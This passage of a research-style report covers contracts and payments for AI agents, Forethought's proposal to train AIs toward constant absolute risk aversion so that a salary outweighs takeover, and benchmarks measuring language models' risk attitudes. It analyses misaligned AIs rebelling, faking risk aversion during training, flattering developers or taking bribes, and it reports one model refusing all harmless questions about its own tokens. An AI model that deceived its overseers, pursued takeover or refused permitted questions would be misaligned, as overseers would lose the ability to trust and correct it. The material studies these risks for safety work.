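Researchers have recently begun to train AI agents under explicit contracts. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider an agent that receives a share of the value of its answers. It secretly chooses which of two language models to use and how many tokens to spend. If a model can reach an accuracy of M at best, its accuracy after x tokens is

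q(x) = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

where k measures how quickly it gets there. The agent's payoff is s × q(x) − c × x, where c is the cost per token. It spends nothing unless its share is above c/(Mk), and more as the share rises. The model also allows for tokens spent before any answer appears, which raise the minimum share. At some higher share, the agent may switch to a more capable and more expensive model. If the agent's choice of model were fixed, the principal's best share would be √(c/(Mk)), which has the same form as Carroll's √(c/E).

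Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small open-weight models on mathematics problems and a general-knowledge test. On the mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at 50% for the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and at 82% for the one with 3 billion. The larger model cost four times as much per token, and the theory predicted that the agent would switch models at a share of 36.7%. A learning algorithm that wasn't given the curves switched at 40.9% after 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each. For most other pairs, the learned threshold was also within about 15% of the prediction. An algorithm in the principal's role tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the predicted optimum.

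For the Llama pair, the fitted values imply that the agent does no work for a share below about 5%, because it pays for its own computing. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth one unit, the principal keeps about 37 units at the best share for the smaller model and 45 at the share that makes the agent switch to the larger one.

In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a principal and two agents together in simple games. The agents differed in a hidden ability, and at each step the principal offered both the same share of whatever they collected. Accepting the offer also subtracted a fixed amount from an agent's reward. The principal learned more slowly than the agents, because otherwise it could have cut the share to zero before they learned to refuse.

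In a coin-collecting game, the three parties earned a total of 3.4 when the principal maximised only its own earnings, compared with 45.5 under a fixed share of two-thirds. A principal that maximised its own earnings but also penalised the variance of wealth among the parties matched the fixed share's total and raised the poorest party's earnings from 11.2 to 14.7. In a more complex trading game, one setting of the variance penalty raised the total to 306.4, compared with 180.7 for the fixed share, but results varied widely between runs, and the other two settings did worse than the fixed share. The variance in these experiments measures inequality between the parties, not risk, and each agent maximises only its expected wealth.

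*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is wrong about how its environment works. Instead of paying a constant share, the principal sets a separate non-negative payment for each change of state. It knows the true probabilities and tries to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions. In small simulated environments with five states and three actions, the principal promised larger payments to a mistaken agent than to a well-informed one but paid out less, because the mistaken agent overestimated its chances of collecting.

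The principal started with about 300 candidate models of the agent's beliefs, and each trial lasted 200 episodes. When the candidates included the correct one and each episode had three steps, the principal identified it. With one step per episode, it sometimes settled on a wrong model, and even small errors in the model could cause significant losses.

Mistaken beliefs can look like risk aversion. An agent that maximises its expected payment but thinks the running example's gamble has a 25% chance of success would value it at $250,000 and choose the safe $300,000. The square-root agent, which knows the true odds, would do the same. Changing the share would not alter either agent's choice, but the mistaken agent would change its mind if it learned the true odds.

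The agents in all three papers maximise expected payoffs. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) also uses a risk-neutral agent, a company that provides language models, and remarks that strict risk aversion makes less sense in its setting. That is reasonable for a large company paid for many small tasks. But changing a risk-neutral agent's share can only affect how much work it does, which model it uses and whether it accepts the contract, not how it ranks two gambles that require the same effort. These experiments therefore can't test whether a smaller share makes a risk-averse AI agent take more risk. To test that, researchers would have to train agents with a curved objective, such as the exponential one, and vary the share while holding the cost of effort fixed.

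## Paying AI systems trained to be risk-averse

A developer could also train an AI system to be risk-averse about money of its own, and then pay it. In June 2026 Forethought published a proposal for this by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They want AI companies to train their systems towards CARA over the money and computing time that the systems control. Their main example is the agent from this report's running example, with α = 0.01.

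Paying risk-averse AIs is meant as a safety measure. Developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intended, and a misaligned AI might try to escape human control to pursue its own. If it is risk-neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would dissuade it. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a small salary instead of attempting a takeover. Forethought presents this as an extra safeguard alongside training AIs to follow instructions, and concedes that it would not deter an AI that was almost certain of success.

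An AI trained to be risk-averse would be of limited use if it were as cautious with its principal's money as with its own. Forethought claims that the right payments can prevent this.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one brings it unlimited resources. The AI's utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5 to it. The developers offer $x for cooperating, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

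0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln(51), or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as $394. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

If the AI is 99% sure of being paid, about $70 is enough. As p falls towards q, the payment needed rises without limit, and if p is no higher than q, no payment is enough. Whether the deal works therefore depends much more on the AI's trust in its developers than on their budget.

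The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. An AI with α = 0.000001 would need $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable system.

A higher α reduces how much the AI must be paid to cooperate, but it can also make the AI prefer a small, nearly certain theft to a larger, riskier payment. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if α is 0.01 but tries to steal the $10 if α is above about 0.07.

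### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Forethought prefers CARA to CRRA partly because every CARA function has an upper bound. An agent with log utility would rebel for a large enough prize, whatever salary it was offered. This objection doesn't apply to CRRA functions with γ above one, which also have an upper bound.

A better reason is that CARA agents do not become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. If a CRRA agent with γ = 2 keeps its existing wealth when its rebellion fails, then at the same 50% and 51% odds the developers would have to offer it 50 times that wealth, which is $5,000 if it has $100 and $50 million if it has $1,000,000. They would have to offer the CARA agent about $393 in both cases.

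CARA agents are also easier to train. To decide whether a CRRA agent has made the right choice, the trainer has to know how much wealth the agent thinks it has, what it expects to earn later and whether it counts money paid to its copies. None of this affects a CARA agent's choices, as long as its other income does not depend on the gamble's outcome.

Finally, an AI might reason its way out of being risk-averse. A CRRA agent that turns down one favourable gamble may accept a hundred independent ones, so its copies might all agree to take their gambles. But a CARA agent that turns down each independent gamble also turns down the whole set. It also maximises expected utility, which makes it immune to the usual money pumps, series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off. Forethought infers that a reflective AI would have little reason to abandon CARA, however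 strange its choices look to humans.

A secure salary doesn't change how a CARA agent ranks projects, so the principal can in theory set the salary high enough to discourage rebellion and choose the share separately to control risk-taking.

### Making the AI risk-neutral with the principal's money

Forethought says that a principal can design payments that lead a risk-averse AI to act as if it were risk-neutral about the principal's wealth, or to show any other attitude to risk the principal wants. It gives hedge funds as a precedent. Most traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money and structure salaries and bonuses accordingly.

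Whether this works depends on the size of the AI's share. In the running example, the AI with α = 0.01 is very cautious with a 0.05% share but nearly risk-neutral with a 0.0005% share.

Suppose this AI has an even chance of receiving a payment or nothing. Its risk premium stays within 1% of the average payoff only if the payment is at most about $4. For an AI with α = 0.000001, the limit is $40,000. The principal has to pay a less risk-averse AI more to dissuade it from rebelling, but can give it much larger bonuses without making it timid.

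A principal that wants to pay more can use the inverse payment schedule only up to some largest gain, because the AI's utility cannot exceed 1. The claim about "any other" attitude needs the same qualification. A proportional share can give the AI the attitude of a CARA principal over any range of gains, but no schedule can do this for a principal with log utility, because log utility has no upper bound.

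Two things weaken the comparison with hedge funds. First, a human trader usually has savings and probably becomes less averse to a given gamble as those savings grow, so a higher salary can make the trader bolder. It doesn't have this effect on a CARA agent, whose aversion to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Second, the usual performance fee can't fall below zero, which can encourage bad bets. Fund managers' pay is evidence that incentives affect risk-taking, but not that anyone knows how to set them to make an agent risk-neutral.

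### Salaries the AI can lose

The salary and the share are independent only if the AI's choice of project can't affect its salary. Forethought suggests paying a salary as long as the AI follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. An AI paid this way might worry that a failed project will look like sabotage and end its salary.

Suppose the AI's salary is worth $800, about twice the minimum, and it also gets a 0.0005% share. The gamble in the running example then pays it $5 or nothing, and the safe project pays $1.50. If its salary is secure, it gambles, but if a failed gamble carries a 0.0007% chance that it loses its salary, it chooses the safe project. The $800 already brings its utility to 0.9997, so a few more dollars add almost nothing, while losing the salary would remove nearly all of its utility.

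Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them. Paying more protects against rebellion but makes this problem worse. The principal can reduce the problem by judging the AI on what it did rather than on how the project turned out, so that an honest failure is no more dangerous to the AI than a success.

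The same fear makes the AI harder to bribe. If its share pays at most $5, an outsider who would profit from the wrong decision might offer it $10. But an AI with an $800 salary would refuse if it thought there was more than about a 0.003% chance that the developers would find out and stop paying it. Forethought adds that the AI could never be sure that the offer wasn't a test. Since the AI cares more about reliable payments than large ones, an outsider it didn't trust could not win it over by offering more.

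### Payment-augmented reinforcement learning

All of this requires an AI that really is risk-averse about money. Developers could describe the desired attitude in the document that sets out a model's character. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. Developers could also offer the AI real gambles and train it to choose the option with the higher expected utility under the target utility function. Forethought calls this resource lottery training. For example, the AI might choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. With α = 0.01, the gamble is worth about $4.88, so the trainer should reward the AI for taking it.

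Lottery training has two drawbacks. Only some of the training steps use lotteries, and the rest, which teach the AI to do its job, might teach it a different attitude to risk. The trainer also has to know what probabilities the AI assigns to the outcomes, which is easy for a roulette bet but hard for most real decisions.

Payment-augmented reinforcement learning avoids both problems by adding payments to ordinary training. The AI attempts its usual tasks and earns its usual rewards, but after each step it also receives money and can see how much. The trainer chooses each payment so that it raises the target utility in proportion to the reward.

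Leaving out discounting, let rₜ be the reward at step t, wₜ the AI's wealth after that step's payment and k a positive constant. The trainer wants

u(wₜ) − u(wₜ₋₁) = k × rₜ

Adding this up over all T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

u(w_T) = u(w₀) + k × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The utility of the AI's final wealth is therefore a constant plus k times its return, so any policy with a higher expected return also has a higher expected utility. This holds even if the trainer doesn't know any of the probabilities.

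For the CARA function, solving for the payment gives

Pₜ = −(1/α) × ln(1 − k × rₜ × e^(α × wₜ₋₁))

Suppose α is 0.01, the AI starts with no money, and k × rₜ is 0.25 at every step. The first payment is −100 × ln(0.75), or about $28.8. The AI now needs more money for the same increase in utility, so the second payment is about $40.5 and the third, which brings its utility to 0.75, is about $69.3. A fourth payment would have to raise its utility to 1, which no finite sum can do.

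The trainer therefore has to cap the rewards and the AI's wealth, and choose k small enough that the expression inside the logarithm stays positive. If an attempt has 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and the AI starts with nothing, k must be below 0.001. With k = 0.0009, an AI that earns the maximum reward at every step receives 9 cents for the first step, 90 cents for the last and about $230 in total. If it starts another attempt with that $230, it can gain only a tenth of its possible utility, so k has to be ten times smaller, which makes the payments for the new attempt the same as for an AI that started with nothing.

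Negative rewards lead to fines. If k × r is −0.25 at the first step, the AI owes about $22, so it needs some money to begin with.

This is the inverse payment schedule applied one step at a time. If the reward is the principal's gain, the same payments would make a CARA agent risk-neutral about that gain, up to the cap. But the inverse schedule is designed for an agent that already has its utility function, while these payments are meant to help create one.

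For example, suppose an AI can give a short answer, which is correct half the time, or a long one, which is correct 80% of the time. A length penalty reduces the reward for a correct long answer. After the rewards are multiplied by k, a correct short answer scores 0.9, a correct long one scores 0.6, and a wrong answer of either length scores 0.

| Answer | Chance of success | Payment for success | Average payment | Average scaled reward |
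|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | $230 | $115 | 0.45 |
| Long | 80% | $92 | $73 | 0.48 |

An AI that tried to maximise its average income would give the short answer. Training gives the long answer a higher average reward, so it discourages risk neutrality about money.

Without the length penalty, only two rewards, and therefore only two payments, would be possible. Any AI that prefers more money to less would then maximise its chance of the larger payment, whatever its attitude to risk, so training could not distinguish a cautious AI from a bold one. Many current training tasks have this problem because they score answers only as right or wrong.

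Forethought thinks developers can overcome this. Penalties for length or bad formatting already create more than two possible returns in most such tasks. The trainer can also let the AI bet on its own success, since a risk-neutral AI will bet more readily than a risk-averse one. Future tasks, such as running a business, will have many degrees of success.

A harder problem is that, under the payment rule, maximising reward and maximising the CARA utility of income require exactly the same behaviour in training. Training therefore doesn't favour an AI that maximises the utility of its income over one that ignores the money and maximises its reward. A developer could end up with a very capable system that has no stable attitude to money, and paying that system a share of the gains would have unpredictable effects.

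### Running a large enterprise

Critics of the proposal point out that an AI running a company with trillions of dollars has to take risks, and that coordinating an industry or solving a hard research problem can be risky too. The standard reply is that the AI is risk-averse only about its own resources. Most human executives are also risk-averse about their own resources, and they still run companies.

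That reply depends on the AI distinguishing its own money from the company's. Forethought describes the AI as risk-averse about the resources under its control, which for a chief executive include the company's money. An AI that treated that money as its own would in effect have a 100% share and would be extremely timid with it. Developers would therefore need to include decisions about other people's money in the training and check that the AI treats that money differently from its own.

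An AI's risk aversion can also affect how it acts for its principal if the AI cares about the outcome for its own sake. Forethought gives the example of an AI that values only human welfare and is as risk-averse about welfare as about money. It might refuse its principal's instruction to take an action that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future.

Payment helps only if the AI expects to use the money to soften the catastrophe. If it thinks it could do so in 90% of cases, the money would fail to soften only one catastrophe in ten, so the AI will accept instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times more likely. If it thinks it could do so in only 50% of cases, it will accept at most a doubling of the risk. For an instruction that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the AI would need to be over 99.9% sure that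 it could receive and spend its pay. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that mainly follow instructions within limits.

### Work that is hard to evaluate

A principal that can't tell good work from bad has to pay the same for both. This matters most for safety research, where a misaligned AI could submit a plan that looks sound but makes a takeover easier. Forethought suggests auditing parts of the work in depth, having another AI argue against it, keeping the AI that did the work unsure how well humans can judge it, or delaying payment until they can judge it.

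Developers can afford to pay the AI later. Suppose the AI thinks that doing good research would end its 50% chance of a successful takeover, and that it has a 51% chance of eventually being paid. An offer worth $394 today is enough, or about $633 paid in five years. The price is lower if the research would leave the AI some chance of a takeover. But the offer works only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work or rebellion is to succeed.

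The AI's incentive to be honest depends on when and for what the developers pay it. If they pay $500 as soon as they like a plan, the AI does best by telling them what they want to hear. They could instead pay $500 to an AI that follows instructions and does nothing suspicious, even if they reject its plan, and add a bonus years later if the plan turns out to be good. An AI that works honestly then earns the same $500 as one that flatters the developers, plus a chance of the bonus.

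For an AI with α = 0.01, however, the bonus is a weak incentive. The $500 brings its utility to 0.993 out of a maximum of 1, so a bonus of any size adds less than 0.007. Suppose honest work has a 50% chance of earning the bonus but is more likely than flattery to make the developers suspicious. If the added suspicion raises the chance of losing the $500 by more than about 0.34 percentage points, the AI prefers flattery. A smaller salary would make the bonus a stronger incentive but do less to prevent rebellion.

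### Stakes beyond those in training

Developers can train an AI with gambles of up to $1,000 and test it with gambles of up to $100,000, but they cannot safely test it with a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already has ambitious goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until its training ends. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, so an AI might acquire it before it can deceive its developers this way. Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies how far such training carries over to much larger stakes, and Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect.

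Even a tiny imperfection could matter. Suppose training produces the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w/10¹²

For prizes up to $100,000, the last term adds at most one ten-millionth, so it would change the AI's decision in almost none of the choices a tester could offer. For a takeover worth $10 trillion, it adds 10, which is ten times the maximum from the rest of the function. At the same 50% and 51% odds, the developers would have to offer this AI about $9.8 trillion to get it to cooperate.

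The problem is less serious for ordinary delegated work, because a small enough share keeps the AI's payments within the tested range even when the principal has billions at stake. This assumes that the AI responds to the size of its own payment and not to the principal's stakes.

### What principal-agent models leave out

The results about shares and payment schedules come from models of people and firms, and some of the models' assumptions are doubtful for very capable AI systems. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An AI paid a share of trading profits might discover a way to manipulate prices that its principal had never considered. An economist can add that action to a model after thinking of it, but can't use the model to estimate how likely such an action is to exist. Carroll's worst-case analysis does allow for unknown actions, but not for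 an agent that gains a lot from harmful ones.

Economists have also rarely studied agents that are more intelligent than their principals. Economists' conclusions tend to depend on the details of the model. For example, the effect of a share on risk-taking can reverse with a different utility function. Applying a general rule about incentives to AI without checking its assumptions would therefore be unwise.

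Most models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. An AI has little recourse if its developers don't pay, and it might be impossible to hold a sufficiently powerful AI to its side of the deal. Forethought proposes addressing the first problem with public commitments, a long record of making small payments as promised, and perhaps a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. The second problem remains for any AI that is confident it would win if it broke the deal.

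Standard models also leave out what the agent does with its pay. If a worker spends a bonus on a weapon and later attacks the employer, the models don't include the employer's loss. Forethought argues that the sums are too small to help an AI take over, and that a risk-averse AI would be very reluctant to invest them in anything risky. At the minimum wage, one copy of an AI would earn about $39 a year and a million copies about $39 million. But if developers paid a thousand times the minimum as a safety margin, a million copies would earn about $39 billion a year, which could buy considerable influence if they pooled it.

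## Testing which risks the agent takes

A principal can't look up an AI agent's utility function, so it has to infer one from the agent's choices. Forethought suggests that AI companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are. A principal that plans to pay a share also needs to know whether a larger share makes the agent take more risk, less risk, or the same amount.

### Finding where the agent switches

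The tester fixes a gamble and asks the agent to choose between it and each of a range of sure amounts. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They used eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it stops choosing the gamble.

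In the running example, the sure gains could rise from $50,000 to $550,000 in steps of $50,000. An agent with α = 0.01 and a 0.05% share would switch to the sure gain somewhere between $100,000 and $150,000. Smaller steps in that range would then locate its certainty equivalent, which is about $137,300.

A tester can't identify an agent's utility function from one certainty equivalent. Suppose an agent with a 0.05% share and no outside wealth values the $1,000,000 gamble at $250,000. The agent could have CRRA utility with γ = ½ or CARA utility with α of about 0.0049. At a 0.0005% share, the CRRA agent would still value the gamble at $250,000, but the CARA agent would value it at about $497,000. The tester should therefore fit both utility functions at one share and check which one predicts the agent's choices at other shares.

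A fuller test also varies outside wealth and the range of outcomes. With three settings of each, three shares, eleven sure amounts and 50 repetitions, the agent makes 14,850 choices. That number is practical for most systems. Mikaelson and colleagues put 17,750 questions to Claude Opus 5 alone.

### Choices that separate the hypotheses

A tester can learn much about which risks an agent takes by asking it a few well-chosen questions. In the next table, the agent first chooses three times between a safe $300,000 for the principal and an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing. It then decides whether to accept a project with a 40% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 60% chance of losing the same amount. The agent receives 0.05% of any gain from that project and bears none of the loss.

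| Agent | 0.05% share, no outside wealth | 0.0005% share, no outside wealth | 0.05% share, $10,000 outside | Losing project, with a payment floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral about its pay | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles | Accepts |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Plays safe | Gambles | Plays safe | Accepts |
| CRRA, γ = ½ | Plays safe | Plays safe | Gambles | Accepts |
| CRRA, γ = ½, ignores outside wealth | Plays safe | Plays safe | Plays safe | Accepts |
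| Ignores its pay, maximises the principal's average gain | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles | Refuses |
| Ignores its pay, cautious with the principal's money | Plays safe | Plays safe | Plays safe | Refuses |

Cutting the share changes only the CARA agent's choice, and adding outside wealth changes only the choice of the CRRA agent that takes its wealth into account. The losing project tests whether the agent responds to its pay at all. A risk-neutral principal would most prefer an agent that gambles all three times and refuses the losing project, but the share would not be the reason that agent behaved well.

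The table assumes particular coefficients. A CARA agent with α = 0.000001 would gamble in all three of the safe-or-gamble choices and look risk-neutral. To detect its risk aversion, the tester could raise the prize to $1 billion and the safe gain to $450 million. With a 0.05% share, the agent would value this gamble the same as a safe gain to the principal of about $438 million, so it would take the $450 million, while a risk-neutral agent would still gamble.

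A wrong answer to a single question can also leave it unclear whether the agent is too bold or too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce an example from the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for training and testing risk aversion. One option is an 82% chance of $749. The other usually pays about $2,000 but has a 14% chance of paying nothing and a 6% chance of paying $10.50. An agent with α = 0.01 takes the $749 option. A risk-neutral agent takes the other because it pays more on average. An agent with α = 0.1 also takes the other, because for that agent even $10.50 is well worth having. Only further questions can show which error led an agent to choose the second option.

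### Losses and rare outcomes

The test should include gambles with a small chance of a large loss, because even-odds gambles reveal little about how an agent treats disasters. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and takes a 0.05% share of its principal's gains and losses. A project has a 99% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses it, while the CRRA agent with γ = ½ and a risk-neutral agent accept. If the tester adds a payment floor, the CARA agent accepts too. An agent may be loss-averse if it refuses an even chance of gaining $1,000,000 or losing $600,000 at both a 0.05% and a 0.0005% share.

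The tester can look for fear of ruin by offering a choice between a 99.9% chance of $1,000,000 and a sure $300,000. An agent with log utility refuses the gamble if it has no other wealth, but accepts it if it already has $100. If an agent still refuses after the tester gives it $100, it is more likely to be following a general rule against risk or doubting the stated odds than fearing ruin.

Offering very large prizes tests whether the agent's utility has a ceiling. If the gamble offers an even chance of $2,000,000 instead of $1,000,000, the CRRA agent with a 0.05% share switches to it from the safe $300,000, but the CARA agent does not switch however large the prize is.

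The tester should state the probabilities of rare events rather than wait for those events to happen in a simulation. Detecting the agent's own rare mistakes still takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a dangerous choice less than 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 independent trials in which the agent makes no such choice.

### Letting the agent choose the stake

To test whether the agent will enlarge its bets when its share falls, the tester can adapt a standard task from experimental economics, named after Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. A fixed project can't show this because the agent doesn't choose its size. In the task, the subject decides how much of an endowment to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar staked earns 15.5 cents on average.

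Suppose the agent manages a $1,000 fund and receives a share of its final value. Whatever the share, a risk-neutral agent stakes the whole $1,000, and an agent with log utility and no outside wealth stakes $62. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 stakes about $59 with a 10% share and $595 with a 1% share. A test at a 10% share would hardly distinguish the CARA agent from the log agent, but a test at 1% clearly would.

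### Does the agent respond to its payment?

None of the experiments described here both varies a language model's share of its principal's gain and measures which gambles the model takes. Sreenivas and Larson varied the share but measured effort, so there is no direct evidence that a smaller share makes a language model take more risks.

Some evidence suggests that models ignore promises of payment. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave two models 60 office-style tasks with checkable answers, in 240 runs. Incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded (p = 0.62). Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that offering models a tip or threatening them generally made no significant difference to their scores on difficult benchmarks.

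Both results are about how well models perform, not which gambles they choose. A model that already tries its hardest might still choose the option that pays it more. With only 240 runs, Su could also have missed a small effect. Still, a principal who sees an agent gamble when its share is tiny shouldn't assume that the share is the reason.

Su argues that a promise counts as an incentive only if the agent can observe it when deciding, it depends on verified results, and it enters the agent's decision. An experimenter can meet the first two conditions by giving the agent an account, paying into it after each result, and letting the agent spend the balance. The experimenter then has to test the third condition, whether the balance affects the agent's decisions.

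In Su's experiment, changing the models' actual resources, such as thinking time, raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. More thinking time helps a model whether or not the model values it, so this result isn't evidence that the models wanted the resources.

An agent might also notice its share but fail to work out how much it would be paid. The tester should ask some questions with only the percentage ("you receive 0.05% of the gain") and others with the payments ("you receive $500 or nothing"). If the answers differ, the agent probably isn't converting the principal's dollars into its own.

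### Textbook answers

Many language models recognise a question about gambles and calculate the average payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues measured each model's certainty equivalent for a 20-token gamble, which is the sure amount the model treats as equal in value to the gamble. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. About 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Two other AI models classified the explanations the models wrote for their choices. Where the model chose the option with the higher average payoff, the share of explanations that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

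Older models could also calculate averages, but they more often chose against them because of the circumstances. Newer models therefore seem to have picked up a habit of applying one formula, which may not carry over beyond quiz questions. An agent that uses the formula to answer a question about a coin flip may not use it when it has to estimate the odds from invoices.

The amount of thinking a model can do also affects the result. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations, answering in a single token. Every model was risk-averse. Most of the recent models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral. The studies used different models and questions, but an agent limited to one token has no tokens to use for calculation, and the older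 GPT models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests were closer to neutral when they could reason before answering. A principal should test the agent with the same thinking time it will have at work.

Mistaken beliefs about the odds can look like caution, so the tester should also ask the agent for its probabilities before it chooses. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly measures how strongly a model reacts as it perceives more risk separately from whether it leans towards caution or boldness at a given level of perceived risk.

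### Wording and format

A real attitude to risk should not depend on which option is listed first. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change the strength of a model's preference. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so the effect appeared when two options were nearly equal. The choices closest to the switching point, which determine the certainty equivalent, are therefore the most sensitive to these changes.

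Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their question in 37 ways. Even excluding the most extreme fifth of the results, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.86 tokens. It also differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly varied. For a model like Opus 5, a small difference in certainty equivalent between two shares of the gains could come from the wording alone. The tester should therefore use the same set of wordings at every share and compare the averages.

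In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses, but reasoning models were not. Conversational models also behaved very differently when they learned the odds from past outcomes instead of a description. Agents at work usually learn from past outcomes, so a test that states the odds could mislead a principal, especially about a conversational model.

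A model can also learn the format of a test. Dhoot and colleagues trained four open-weight models to be risk-averse, either by describing a cautious character or by training directly on questions from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. They then changed the format, for example by requiring a tool call (an instruction that makes software act) or by placing the decision within a longer task.

On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the benchmark-trained versions. On the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. But when the researchers let models divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those versions often put all of it into the gamble, which menu tests alone would not have shown.

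### Hypothetical questions and real tasks

Most of these experiments ask a model what it would do with hypothetical money, and people tend to be more cautious when the money is real. Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make the stakes more realistic by telling models that their tokens would determine consequences such as extra computing power, stronger training towards helpfulness, or dollars for a human user. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards caution. However, the consequences were only described in a prompt, and the researchers don't claim that the models believed them.

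Realistic details in a test can affect an agent's choice for reasons other than risk. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averaged 45. By the usual measure this is strong risk aversion, but the model wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake. An agent that doesn't want more of something can turn down a gamble over it without disliking risk. The same problem arises with gambles over money if the agent has no use for it.

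Refusals also complicate testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no consequences. It refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main comparisons. Counting refusals as safe choices would exaggerate the model's caution, and dropping them would leave an unrepresentative set of questions.

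The best check is to put the same choice in the agent's ordinary work. For example, a purchasing agent paid into a real account could have to choose between two suppliers with known failure rates. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences are only weakly related to what they do as agents, and caution that models may recognise artificial tests. If the agent's choices at work differ from its answers to direct questions, the principal should rely on the choices.

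### Larger stakes

An agent's attitude to risk may change with the size of the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly what fraction of the average payoff each model would give up to avoid the risk.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
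| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. A CRRA agent with no other wealth doesn't fit the models in the table, because it would give up the same percentage at every scale. A CARA agent fits them much worse. If it gave up 5% at $10, it would give up about 48% at $1,000. Claude Opus 5's results correspond to a γ that rises from about 0.4 to about 1.1 as the stakes grow a millionfold.

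This is a mild form of increasing relative risk aversion, under which a smaller share should lead an agent to take more risk. If Opus 5 treated its share of a gain the way it treats these gambles, cutting its average payment from $10 million to $10 would reduce its premium from 15% to 5%. Ordinary changes in the share would have much smaller effects.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) reported more stable behaviour in *AI as Decision-Maker*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference. They gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each, and in three of the tasks they also multiplied the stakes by 10 and 100. In one of these three, an investment task, the models' ranking by boldness at the original stakes explained 73% of the variation in their ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. In the other two, it explained between 45% and 64%. This doesn't contradict the later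 results, because a ranking can stay the same while every model becomes more cautious.

Zhang and colleagues studied how far trained caution carries over to larger stakes. They used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and direct changes to the model's internal activity to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously between small gambles. Dhoot and colleagues report that the caution learned from worked examples partly carried over to much larger payoffs, though all the gambles were hypothetical.

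### Whose money it is

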